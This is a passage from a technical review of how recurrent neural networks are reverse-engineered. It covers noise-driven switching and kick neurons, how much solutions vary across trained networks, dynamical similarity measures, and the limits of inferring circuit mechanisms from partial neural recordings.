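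Their mathematical argument for the variance relationship is weaker than it looks. They split the effect of noise into a part that averages to zero and a second-order part that scales with variance. Calculating the second-order part requires the curvature of the response function, which for a ReLU is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. For units below threshold, they instead used the square of the first-order effect. That square scales with variance in any network, so the calculation would match the variance relationship regardless of how this network works.

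Evidence from training links the orbits to performance, though only by timing. The networks began with a stable fixed point, passed through a brief unstable period and then developed orbits. The training error fell, levelled off and fell again, and the second fall coincided with this change in all six networks examined.

### Where the noise decides

Linearising around the fixed point helps little here because the noise keeps the state away from it. Torre and colleagues instead started many short runs from each location on the orbit and measured the *residency time*, the average number of steps until a different output has the highest logit. They also counted how often the leading logit reversed direction before that happened, and used the Jacobian to count the unstable directions.

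| Zone | Residency time (steps) | Reversals of the leading logit | Unstable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | 5–20 | Almost none |
| Kick-zone | 2–8 | 2–4 | A few, the most of any zone |
| Transition | Less than 2 | Less than 1 | Fewer than in kick-zones |

In a cluster, the state moves around but doesn't get far. In the kick-zone downstream, some deviations begin to grow, and in a transition the state moves directly toward the other cluster. The distribution of reversals has two peaks, which supports the distinction between clusters and transitions, but the exact cut-offs of 8 and 2 steps seem to have been chosen more for convenience.

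These zones reveal a difference from the HMM that the output measures could miss. The two-state HMM has no memory, so the expected wait until the next switch is always 20 steps, but in the network the wait shrinks as the hidden state approaches the exit. Someone who could read the hidden state would therefore often see a switch coming. The network might also produce too few short stays, because it has to cross a cluster before it can leave, whereas 23% of the HMM's stays last five steps or fewer. A histogram of stay lengths would show whether it does.

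Torre and colleagues tested the role of noise in each zone by running 30 trajectories from the same state with the noise kept identical, partly redrawn or fully redrawn. Trajectories that started in a cluster spread out, some crossing the kick-zone and others turning back, while those that started in a transition stayed together. Since only the noise differed, this is direct evidence that noise influences when the network leaves a cluster and has little effect on its path afterwards. The result held in networks trained on all four chains.

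It is unclear which of those networks the main figure for this experiment shows, because the text refers to the two-state network and the caption to five-state models. The published NeurIPS version has the same mismatch. This doesn't undermine the result, since the appendix repeats the experiment for every chain. But tracing a single network from population flow to single neurons requires the appendix plots of the two-state network, the one whose individual neurons were studied.

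The appendix also contains an error. To decide which directions are unstable, Torre and colleagues transform each eigenvalue λ into (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) and treat a negative real part as contraction. An eigenvalue of 0.5, which halves a deviation at every step, becomes +3, which would count as expansion. If the code had the same error, it would have labelled nearly every direction in a cluster unstable. The reported counts of unstable directions are small, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

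### Six kick neurons

The zones describe where the flow becomes unstable but not why it does so there. In a ReLU network, the explanation lies in which units are on. The Jacobian is

J = D W

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit above its threshold and a 0 for each unit below it. A unit that is off has a row of zeros, so small changes elsewhere have no effect on it. As soon as it crosses the threshold, its incoming weights enter the Jacobian. A few units turning on can therefore change the local dynamics abruptly.

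In a 150-unit network trained on the two-state HMM, Torre and colleagues found two groups of three neurons, which they call *kick neurons*, that cross their thresholds as the network's state moves between clusters. Each triplet corresponds to one direction of travel. Its total input is strongly negative in the cluster that the state is leaving, close to zero in the kick-zone and positive during the transition. The neurons in a triplet excite one another and inhibit the other triplet.

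As a hypothetical example of mutual excitation, suppose each neuron in a triplet excites the other two with a weight of 0.6. When all three are on, equal activity across them grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 per step, before any other input, but when they are off, it doesn't grow. A small random push near the threshold can therefore start a self-reinforcing change.

Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, feed the triplets. Each group excites itself and one triplet, and inhibits the other group and the other triplet. Torre and colleagues call them *noise-integrating populations*, because self-excitation lets a group accumulate random input over several steps. In their account, one population's activity builds up until its triplet crosses the threshold, and the triplet then drives the state to the other cluster. In recordings of the network's activity, each population is active together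 with its triplet, in alternation with the other pair, which fits this sequence.

Torre and colleagues describe the kick neurons' activity without giving a numerical criterion, so another researcher couldn't be sure of selecting the same six. The kick neurons' contribution to the second-order noise effect also suggests that they are important, but the paper describes them as the dominant components of that effect in the main text and only as among the largest in the appendix. Torre and colleagues also give no rule for assigning neurons to the integrating populations. If they grouped neurons by their weights onto the triplets, the finding that each population excites one triplet and inhibits the other would partly follow from the grouping.

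### Silencing and doubling them

The interventions are the strongest evidence for the mechanism. Torre and colleagues multiplied either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise-driven input these neurons receive from the integrating populations by a factor μ. They compared each altered run with a normal one that started from the same state and received the same noise. The runs lasted 60 steps, and a two-state HMM stays in one state for that long only about 5% of the time.

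With μ = 0, the state stayed in its cluster, both when Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons and when they removed the noise drive. Altering neurons outside the integrating populations did not disrupt switching. Silencing the kick neurons also removed pairs of complex eigenvalues near the border between decay and growth. They interpret this as the collapse of the orbit. With μ = 2, those pairs remained and the state overshot the opposite cluster, much as it does with stronger noise.

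The weights alone only suggested a link from neurons to flow, and these results test it. Silencing six neurons, 4% of the network, stops the orbit. But this does not establish that the neurons *start* the transition. According to the appendix, each triplet stays on in the cluster where the state arrives, so it might be needed to hold the state there. Silencing it for the whole run would prevent a switch in either case. The timed silencing described in the last section could distinguish the two roles. If a triplet only starts the transition, silencing it after the state has arrived should do no harm.

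Doubling a kick neuron's activity can't settle the matter either. The neuron is silent in the cluster before a transition, so doubling has no effect until the neuron has already turned on. It can make a kick larger but can't start one. A better test would add activity to a silent triplet while the state is in the middle of a cluster. If the account is right, the state should leave the cluster at once, without waiting for noise to accumulate, and adding the same amount of activity to three other neurons should usually not make it leave.

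As a control, Torre and colleagues altered neurons outside the integrating populations, but they do not report matching these to the kick neurons in number or activity. The most informative comparison would be with other neurons that turn on during the transition. They also plot trajectories without giving a switching rate for each condition, so it is hard to tell how often an intervention failed.

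Removing the noise drive shows that the kick neurons need it, but not that the populations add up noise over time, as their name implies. To test this, one could check whether the noise accumulated by each population predicts the step of the next switch. One could also build a reduced model with only the two populations and the two triplets, give it the same noise as the full network, and compare switch times. Torre and colleagues do not run such a model.

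### From one network to a general claim

The study's parameter sweep was large. The four chains, three network sizes and four numbers of noise inputs give 48 combinations, and three random starts for each make 144 networks. Another six trained on the fully connected and ring models bring the total to 150. Torre and colleagues kept only the runs that converged, without reporting how many did, and note that convergence became less consistent for targets with more states. They then examined one network per target in depth, each with 150 units and 100 noise inputs. The evidence thins out towards the lower levels:

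| Finding | Networks shown |
|---|---|
| One fixed point without input, orbits with noise | 6 |
| Clusters, kick-zones and transitions | 6 |
| Redrawn noise matters in clusters but not in transitions | 4 |
| Wiring of kick neurons and integrating populations | 5 |
| Kick neurons crossing their threshold in the kick-zone | 1 |
| Effects of silencing and doubling | 1 |

The orbits and the pattern of wiring therefore recur across targets, but the causal evidence comes from a single network. Repeating the interventions on the other two-state networks would have shown whether the circuit depends on the random starting weights. Each network took only 5 to 20 minutes to train, according to the paper.

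One analysis used three networks for each chain to examine how the networks handle chains with more states. A network trained on a five-state chain keeps the same kind of orbit as before instead of forming five slow regions. Its output weights line up less closely with the plane of that orbit, which makes the output probabilities change more gradually. So a network can reproduce an HMM's outputs without containing anything that corresponds to the HMM's individual states, and counting the network's slow regions would give the wrong number of hidden states.

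The network trained on the fully connected model has three slow regions joined by three orbits. Torre and colleagues describe it as a composition of three copies of the basic mechanism. Part of the evidence is a separate plot of the activity that belongs to two of the regions. This does little to support the claim, because any selection of two regions will tend to show movement back and forth between them. The weights are better evidence, because they contain three groups of kick neurons, each exciting itself and inhibiting the others, as the triplets do in the smaller case.

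However, three separate copies of a circuit with two kick groups would have six groups. This network has three, so the orbits must share them, and the integrating populations were identified separately for each orbit. The abstract's phrase "modular reuse" could mean that the parts work independently or only that they look alike. Silencing one group would help distinguish these readings. If the parts are independent, the network should lose the transitions that depend on that group and still switch normally between the other two regions.

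Torre and colleagues acknowledge that their targets are simple, with symmetric transitions and only two or three kinds of output, unlike most natural behaviour. They mention preliminary analyses of animal behaviour that suggest the mechanism generalises, but present no data from those analyses.

### Does it rely on stochastic resonance?

Torre and colleagues also identify the mechanism with a known phenomenon, self-induced stochastic resonance. In their list of contributions, they say the mechanism relies on this phenomenon, but in the section devoted to it they make the weaker claim of a resemblance and an "analogous regime".

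In this kind of resonance, noise alone produces regular oscillations in a system that would otherwise be at rest. Savaliya and Yamakou (2025), in *Self-induced stochastic resonance*, explain it with a model neuron that has a fast variable and a slow one. The fast variable sits in one of two valleys, separated by a barrier of height ΔU. Noise of strength σ takes it over the barrier after an average time proportional to

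exp(2ΔU / σ²)

Meanwhile, the slow variable drifts and lowers the barrier. Because the waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier height, it drops sharply over a short stretch of this drift. When the exponent falls from 10 to 5, the wait becomes about 150 times shorter. The jump therefore happens at almost the same point in every cycle, where the waiting time matches the time scale of the slow drift, and this makes the rhythm nearly regular.

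The trained networks share some of these features, coming to rest without noise and alternating between slow and fast movement. However, in *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance*, which Torre and colleagues cite for the phenomenon, Zhu and Nakao (2021) apply noise to the fast variable, whereas in the account of the trained networks the slow populations accumulate it. Zhu and Nakao also find that stronger noise makes the orbit smaller because the jumps come earlier, but the networks' orbits get larger.

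Regularity poses a deeper problem. Savaliya and Yamakou measure regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. It is close to 0 for a regular rhythm and 1 for events at random times. For the two-state HMM, the coefficient is 0.97 for single stays in a state and 0.69 for full cycles of two stays. A network that copies this HMM faithfully must therefore switch irregularly, without a coherent rhythm. Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic but do not report the coefficient.

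Coherence resonance is another possible label. It also produces regular oscillations from noise, but in systems that are close to oscillating without it. According to *Control of coherence resonance by self-induced stochastic resonance* (2019), both phenomena involve an optimal noise amplitude. The published equation of the trained networks allows no such optimum. Doubling the noise doubles every state and every logit, so the same output has the largest logit at each step and the switches happen at the same times. So neither label fits if the networks have no biases.

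If they do have biases, the question is open, and it would help to run the trained network at many noise levels and plot the coefficient of variation against the noise. A clear dip towards zero at some level would support a resonance, while a flat line would count against it. The evidence from the interventions on the kick neurons would hold either way, since it does not depend on what the phenomenon is called.

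## Evidence from many trained networks

Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons of a single network, and repeating the test on that network would not show whether other networks have kick neurons. Training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different mechanisms that perform the task equally well. A mechanism found in one network may therefore exist only because of that network's particular starting weights.

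### The network as the unit of replication

For a claim about trained networks in general, the unit of replication is the network, because all of a network's trials and neurons depend on the same weights and share any accidents of the training that produced them. Ten thousand trials from one network therefore count as one observation, just as 10,000 measurements of one person count as one observation about human height. At least one peer reviewer has objected to claims that rested on a single trained network.

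Suppose that a share p of the networks produced by some training procedure lack the mechanism. The chance that n independently trained networks all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n do have it, we can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Networks examined, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on exceptions |
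|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |

Even if all four networks tested have the mechanism, most networks could still lack it. The bound on the share of networks with the mechanism applies only to the population from which the networks were randomly sampled, usually networks with one architecture trained on one task with one set of training settings. Discarding runs that fail to converge narrows that population further, and choosing the network with the clearest mechanism makes the calculation invalid.

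### Same fixed points, different geometry

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks of different designs arrive at the same mechanism. They used three tasks: the three-bit memory, the sine-wave task, and adding up one of two noisy inputs. They trained vanilla, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM networks with two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of these 96 combinations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

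They first compared *representational geometry*, the shape formed by the states a network visits. Their main measure, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), takes two networks' responses to the same inputs, keeps the directions that account for most of the activity in each, and finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best between the two. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function under this measure.

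On the adding task, SVCCA also scored trained ReLU networks as more similar, on average, to untrained ReLU networks, which can't do the task, than to trained tanh networks. A high SVCCA score can therefore reflect the activation function more than the computation.

The fixed points agreed much better across networks. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network's fixed points into a graph by starting the state 100 times a short distance from each point and recording where it went. These graphs were very similar in all four architectures. On the sine-wave task, the networks had the same structure as Sussillo and Barak's, with one unstable fixed point for each frequency.

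On the adding task, all the architectures had an approximate line attractor, but the arrangement of its fixed points varied with the activation function. Vanilla networks stored the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many such modes.

Two choices in the study make the networks more likely to agree. To compare the graphs, the researchers needed the same number of fixed points in every network, so they discarded networks with an unusual number. These were less than 10% of the total, but they are the most likely exceptions. The researchers also searched for the best learning rate and related settings for each combination, so their sample contains only well-tuned networks. The evidence supports the claim that each of these tasks has a typical fixed-point structure, but not that every trained network must have it.

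### Several solutions to one task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, reached what they call a superficially opposite conclusion. They began with a network of two neurons and four weights. Its state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10, but is unconstrained afterwards. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random weights and found qualitatively different solutions. Some networks settle at a fixed point near the target, some circle through the target on a limit cycle, and others pass through it once and then decay to zero.

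They then trained 400 vanilla networks on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first pulse at a slow point, and others stored it in a limit cycle. In another, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must respond after an equal interval. Some networks used the same path through state space to time both intervals, while others used separate paths.

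Testing the networks on longer intervals than those used in training revealed further differences. To classify the networks, Turner and colleagues reduced each one to a small graph. Each node is a group of states with the same output and the same possible pasts and futures, and the arrows show what happens after an input or as time passes. On the interval task, four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. A researcher who examined ten networks at random would have a 48% chance of seeing none of the remaining 7%.

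The same task shows that the bound on exceptions doesn't extend to other architectures. One type of solution appeared in none of the 400 vanilla networks, so it probably makes up less than 0.75% of the solutions this training procedure finds for vanilla networks, but it was the most common type among GRUs.

Turner and colleagues suggest that their tasks allow more variety because the output matters only once, at the end of a trial, whereas the 2019 tasks require an informative output at every step. The networks they trained to add up one of two inputs differed in degree but not in kind, which fits this suggestion. The tasks differ in other ways too, so a better test would use a single task and change only how often the network must produce an informative output.

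Whether two networks count as having different solutions also depends on the conditions tested. The two most common types on the interval task behaved similarly during the trained intervals and differed only after the response, so the distinction matters only to someone who needs to know what the network does beyond a normal trial.

### Competing mechanisms for short-term memory

Memory tasks have produced particularly varied solutions. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) sorted trained networks into four memory mechanisms: separate fixed points for each memory, a slow manifold leading to a single fixed point, a limit cycle, and a mixture of fixed points and cycles. Noise can cause errors by pushing a state into the wrong basin of attraction when memories have separate fixed points, or off the correct slow manifold when they don't.

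Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained over 35,000 networks to find out what determines which short-term memory mechanism a network learns (*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*). In their simplest task, the network has to output 0 during a delay and then 1 for a short response period. One solution uses slow points, which hold the state back until the delay is over, and the other uses a limit cycle that reaches the response region at the right time. Both make neurons fire in sequence, and they look alike within the trial. Afterwards, the slow-point network settles down, while the limit-cycle network repeats its response each time it goes around the cycle.

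The mechanism depended on the delay and on the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight changes during training. Short delays and low learning rates allowed slow points, while longer delays or higher rates favoured limit cycles. Still longer delays or higher rates prevented learning. One network first formed slow points, then replaced them with a limit cycle later in training, so the mechanism found can also depend on when training stops.

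A simplified limit cycle shows why long delays require small weight changes. Let x(t) = sin(2πrt), with an output of 0 while x is positive and 1 while it is negative. For a delay T, the correct speed is r = 1/(2T), so that x completes half a cycle in that time. If r falls below 1/(2(T + R)), where R is the length of the response, the output stays at 0 for the whole trial. Small changes in r then do not affect the error, so training cannot use the error to correct r.

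With T = 100 and R = 10, the correct speed is 0.005 and the threshold is about 0.00455, a gap of 0.00045. With T = 200, the gap is only 0.00012. Doubling the delay therefore cuts the margin for error to about a quarter.

Kurtkaya and colleagues calculate that the highest workable learning rate is inversely proportional to the delay raised to a power of 2 to 3 for the simplified limit cycle, and 4 to 5 for a similar slow-point model. Doubling the delay thus divides that rate by 4 to 8 for the cycle and by 16 to 32 for slow points, which explains why cycles replace slow points at long delays. In large networks trained to remember which of two cues they had seen, the measured power was about 2.4. When the networks also had to output zero for a while after responding, it was about 1.57, below the predicted range. The simplified models therefore explain the direction of the effect better than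 its size.

Requiring that final period of zeros also eliminated the slow-point solutions, leaving limit cycles. A researcher could easily treat this requirement as a minor detail of the task. Papers on mechanisms also often pass over the learning rate, but a study that uses only one value could find the same mechanism in 100 networks and miss the other mechanism.

Networks trained on other tasks also reach varied solutions. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found phase codes, which carry information in the timing of an oscillation, in only some of its training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* found that networks trained on the same task with the same error measure developed several internal structures, but the population producing the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent in most runs.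 Comparing runs can therefore show which parts of a mechanism recur when the whole mechanism varies.

Training many networks from random starting weights also reveals only the solutions that training tends to find. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) looked for others by training networks one after another and penalising each new network if a linear model could predict its activity from that of earlier networks. On every task tested, the resulting networks avoided fixed-point attractors and slow manifolds, and tended to store information in changing patterns of activity. Some did better than ordinary networks under difficult conditions not used in training. So if 1,000 ordinary networks all use fixed points, this is good evidence about what ordinary training produces, but it doesn't show that the task requires them.

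### Limit cycles in recurrent policies

A recurrent policy is an RNN that controls an agent, choosing each action from its hidden state and latest observation. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that trained policies settle into limit cycles across a variety of tasks, training methods and architectures. In a limit cycle, the hidden state repeats a closed loop and returns to it after a disturbance. The paper argues that these cycles make recurrent policies more robust than policies without recurrence.

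These cycles belong to the combined system of network and environment, so they don't show that the network can oscillate by itself. For example, suppose a single unit follows the rule h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t). If its input alternates between +1 and −1, its state settles into alternating between about +0.67 and −0.67, and any disturbance halves at every step. Without input, the state decays to zero. A walking agent also receives repetitive observations, which could drive its network in the same way. Holding the observations constant would test whether the cycle continues without that drive, but a policy that stops cycling might still need its recurrence to coordinate with the environment.

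### Measuring whether dynamics are the same

Comparing thousands of networks requires an automatic measure of similarity. The mathematical ideal is *topological conjugacy*. Two systems with update rules f and g are conjugate if a continuous, reversible map φ translates the states of one into states of the other so that

g(φ(h)) = φ(f(h))

Updating a state and then translating it must give the same result as translating it first and then updating it. Since nobody knows φ for two trained networks, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced an approximation called dynamical similarity analysis (DSA). It has four steps:

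1. Run both networks on the same inputs and record their hidden states.
2. Join each state to several earlier ones to make a longer vector.
3. Reduce these vectors to a smaller number of coordinates and fit a matrix A that predicts the next vector from the current one.
4. Rotate or reflect the coordinates of one network until the two matrices match as closely as possible. The remaining difference is the distance.

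In symbols, the distance is

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections. Here C⁻¹ translates a vector into the second network's coordinates, A₂ updates it and C translates it back. A linear matrix can describe nonlinear dynamics because a nonlinear system can behave linearly when enough variables describe it, an idea known as Koopman theory. The earlier states supply the extra variables.

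Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 networks trained on the three-bit memory task. A geometric measure grouped the networks by architecture, but DSA did not, and it gave distances close to zero. They then compared networks that had either two attractors, a line attractor, or a single fixed point. They chose the inputs so that all three kinds followed the same average path. DSA distinguished the three kinds because noise pushed individual trials off that path and revealed how each network responded. *Disentangling recurrent neural dynamics with stochastic representational geometry* shows that geometric measures can also compare noisy dynamics if they include the fluctuations around the average.

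Whether two networks count as having the same dynamics can still depend on the measure. Consider two memories, h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) and h(t+1) = 0.5h(t). Both have one attracting fixed point at 0, so their fixed-point graphs are identical, and they are topologically conjugate. The DSA distance between them is 0.4, because the fitted matrices are the single numbers 0.9 and 0.5. But Ostrow and colleagues also define a version of DSA that measures the angle between the matrices, which is 0 here. The first memory takes more than six steps to lose half its value and the second takes one, so whether they count as the same should depend on whether duration matters to the claim.

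*InputDSA* points out that DSA may also classify two similar systems as different if they receive different inputs, and introduces a version that accounts for inputs. For example, when the unit with the rule h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t) receives the alternating input, each state is the negative of the one before, so the best linear fit is −1. Under a constant input of 1, the state stays at 2 and the best fit is +1. Neither fit recovers the true value of 0.5, and DSA would find a distance of 2 between the unit and itself. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes another alternative, based on conjugacy.

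### What makes solutions more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used DSA to measure how much solutions vary, which they call solution degeneracy. The study appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 and covered 3,400 networks and four tasks, with 50 random starts for each condition. Besides the average DSA distance, they measured the distance between weight matrices after matching the units as closely as possible. To compare behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when trials or delays were twice as long as in training.

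| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random patterns. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar on the training task but made their errors on longer trials more varied. Networks with similar dynamics under familiar conditions may therefore behave differently under new ones.

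The first row of the table supports the *contravariance principle* of Cao and Yamins, which holds that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions. One experiment is also relevant to Turner and colleagues' suggestion about output. When networks had to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign, their dynamics became more alike. The added requirement also increased the demand on memory, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra output.

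The fall in weight variation in larger networks may be partly an artefact of how Huang and colleagues compare networks of different sizes. They divide the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights, N². But between unrelated random matrices whose entries have the same spread at every size, the distance grows only in proportion to N, so dividing it by N² gives a value that halves whenever N doubles. In this experiment the spread of the starting weights grows with N, but the value for unrelated matrices would still fall by roughly 30% with each doubling. Comparing each result with the value for unrelated matrices of the same size would show how much of the fall is real.

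For the dynamics, Huang and colleagues did compute a baseline, by splitting each network's recorded trajectories into two sets and measuring the DSA distance between them. On the simplest memory task, the 95% interval for this baseline was 0.011 to 0.013. Across tasks, the distances between different networks were on average about ten times their baseline. Ostrow and colleagues had judged memory networks equivalent because their distances were close to zero on a scale that runs to π. The two results are compatible, because a difference can be much larger than sampling noise and still too small to indicate a different mechanism.

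An average distance also doesn't show how many mechanisms there are. Suppose 50 networks use two mechanisms, and the distance between two networks is 1 if their mechanisms differ and 0 otherwise. If the networks split 25 to 25, the average distance is 0.51. If they split 45 to 5, it falls to 0.18, though there are still two mechanisms. Huang and colleagues leave to future work whether the factors they studied favour particular kinds of solution. Answering that would require classifying the networks, as Turner and colleagues did, and counting how many use each mechanism.

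## Evidence from known circuits and brain recordings

Neuroscientists often fit an RNN to brain recordings and reverse-engineer it in place of the brain circuit. This works only if a network that reproduces the activity also has the circuit's mechanism. Researchers can't check this with brain recordings alone, because they don't know the circuit's mechanism, so they first test their methods on systems whose mechanisms they know.

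The standard analyses failed the known-answer test on the microprocessor, but a processor is very unlike a brain. Other known-answer tests use simulated neurons. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (2022) simulates a chaotic system with 3 or 10 variables, mixes these at random into the firing rates of 10 or 100 artificial neurons, and generates random spikes from those rates. The method being tested receives only the spikes, and the researcher compares the dynamics it infers with the simulated system's equations. Versteeg and colleagues' Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark (2025), which *JEDI* (2026) cites, provides simulated datasets and measures for scoring models of neural dynamics.

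### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used a more lifelike test, a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. They knew every connection in its neural circuit, which has 36 units in three groups. Eight early units receive motion signals from the eyes and retain them for a while. Twenty-four late units combine the signals from both eyes and have no memory of their own. Four command units control swimming and turning.

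The researchers recorded 400,000 time steps of activity while the fish saw four patterns of motion. They used three patterns for training and ordinary testing and kept the fourth as a new stimulus. Each model had to predict all 36 units for 256 steps, given the visual input and whether the fish was swimming. A language model wrote and revised the code for up to 500 candidate models per search, guided by their prediction errors. One search had no information about the circuit's structure. The other received these facts:

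- which units belong to which group
- that each early unit depends on its own past, on one particular visual signal and on whether the fish is swimming
- that each late unit depends only on the current activity of the early units, with a true-or-false table of which of the 192 possible connections exist
- that the command units depend on their own past and on the late units

The constraints did not include the strength of any connection or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. For each search, the table gives the errors of the best-scoring model and the median errors of the top 50. Activity ranges from 0 to 1.

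| Error | Best, unconstrained | Best, constrained | Median, unconstrained | Median, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| New stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Effective connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Recovery from a push, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Recovery from a push, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

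The best constrained and unconstrained models both predicted activity almost perfectly for familiar stimuli, but the unconstrained one failed on the new stimulus. Its effective connectivity, a Jacobian averaged over several states, helps explain why. The model's late units depend mainly on their own past activity, although the real ones have no such recurrence. Under the familiar stimuli, past activity predicted the late units about as well as their true inputs would have, so training did not penalise this dependence.

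The constrained model recovered which connections from early to late units are excitatory and which are inhibitory, along with their relative strengths. It did not discover that the late units lack recurrence, because the constraints already ruled it out. The experiment therefore shows that activity can reveal the signs and strengths of connections when the wiring diagram is available, but not that the method can find the diagram itself.

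Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by their error on new stimuli, and regard a low error as a strong sign of the correct mechanism. Their own scores only partly support this, because some models generalised fairly well with the wrong connectivity. On the new stimulus, the median error of the top 50 unconstrained models was about 17 times smaller than that of the best-scoring one, yet their connectivity was nearly as wrong.

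The connectivity score also has a weakness. Lueckmann and colleagues computed it without visual input, at 11 states in which all 36 units are equally active. The fish may never enter these states, so a model could score badly even if it is accurate in every state the fish does enter. This problem does not affect the evidence from the failure on the new stimulus.

When the true circuit was run without its visual input, its activity decayed to rest, so it predicted the recordings worse than assuming that activity stays the same. Someone who ranked models by prediction error without knowing the input would have rejected the correct mechanism. Real recordings are likely to be harder still, because this test had no unrecorded units and no mistakes in the wiring diagram.

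### Recording a few neurons

Even the largest recordings capture only a tiny fraction of the neurons in most cortical circuits. To find out how much this matters, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues built a line attractor and a feedforward chain, two networks that each keep a running total of their input (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, 2024). In the chain, each pattern of activity triggers the next, so a memory lasts only until it reaches the end.

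They recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five variables to each recording. Both models fit the data excellently and looked like line attractors. An earlier study had introduced the score log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, and counted a network as an approximate line attractor if it scored above 1. Both models scored above 6, which means their slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next, although the real chain has no such slow mode.

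A smaller chain shows how this can happen. Suppose a pulse travels along 20 units, one per step, and an extra unit adds up the activity of the whole chain. The extra unit then stays at 1 for 20 steps before dropping to 0. Someone who records only this unit for 15 of those steps will see a constant value and fit the rule h(t+1) = h(t), a perfect memory with an eigenvalue of 1, even though all the eigenvalues of the full network are 0. Setting the extra unit to 0 for one step would reveal the difference, because the chain would return it to 1 at the next step, whereas a unit that sustained its own activity would stay at 0.

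Qian and colleagues then analysed linear networks driven by noise, for which they could calculate the fitted weights exactly. When the original network had symmetric weights, recording only some of its neurons did not make its longest time constant look longer, and the fit could recover a true line attractor. But for a feedforward chain, the fit approached a spurious line attractor as the unrecorded part of the chain grew.

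Low-rank networks can be misleading in the same way if their m and n vectors do not overlap. With 5% of the neurons recorded, a rank-two network without any slow mode appeared to have a line attractor, and a rank-three network appeared to have a plane of slow points. In nonlinear networks, all four fitting methods tested produced the wrong attractors, including limit cycles that the original did not have. Adding hidden units for the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

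A line attractor in a fitted model is therefore weak evidence for one in the brain. Failing to find one in the model would be more informative, at least where the theory applies, because the fits recovered real line attractors well. This affects several recent papers that have used fitted models to propose that line attractors accumulate internal drives or rewards.

Better fitting methods may not remove the difficulty. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that even in an idealised case, where the researcher knows the true weights of every recorded neuron, the reconstructed dynamics can differ greatly from the real ones if the recording is extremely sparse. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) finds a related problem in a single model neuron, where a fitted model that recovers the values of hidden variables may still have the wrong rules for how those values change.

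### Connections that are not there

Recording every neuron would still not guarantee that the inferred wiring is correct. Das and Fiete's *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* shows that even sophisticated methods tend to infer connections between neurons that are strongly correlated but unconnected. This happens when the model used for inference differs from the true dynamics, which is unavoidable with a real brain.

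Suppose neuron A drives neurons B and C, which are not connected to each other. At each step A is −1, 0 or 1, and at the next step B and C are both 1 if A was 1, and 0 otherwise. A researcher records all three neurons and fits a linear model that predicts C from the previous values of A and B. If A's value is redrawn at random in only 1% of steps, the best fit, even with unlimited data, gives the nonexistent connection from B a weight of 0.93 and the real connection from A a weight of 0.04. This happens because a linear model cannot reproduce the threshold applied to A, while B already reflects that threshold and, because A rarely changes, nearly always equals C's next value.

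If A instead takes a new random value at every step, B's current value is unrelated to A's. The best fit then gives B a weight of 0 and A a weight of 0.5. The model still gets the threshold wrong, but it now finds the right connection. For this reason, Das and Fiete propose recording the circuit under strong noise or after a large disturbance. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) suggests a simple suppressive input for this purpose. In a passage quoted by Medical Xpress (2020), Das and Fiete report that simple correlations from enough data of this kind could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to undisturbed activity.

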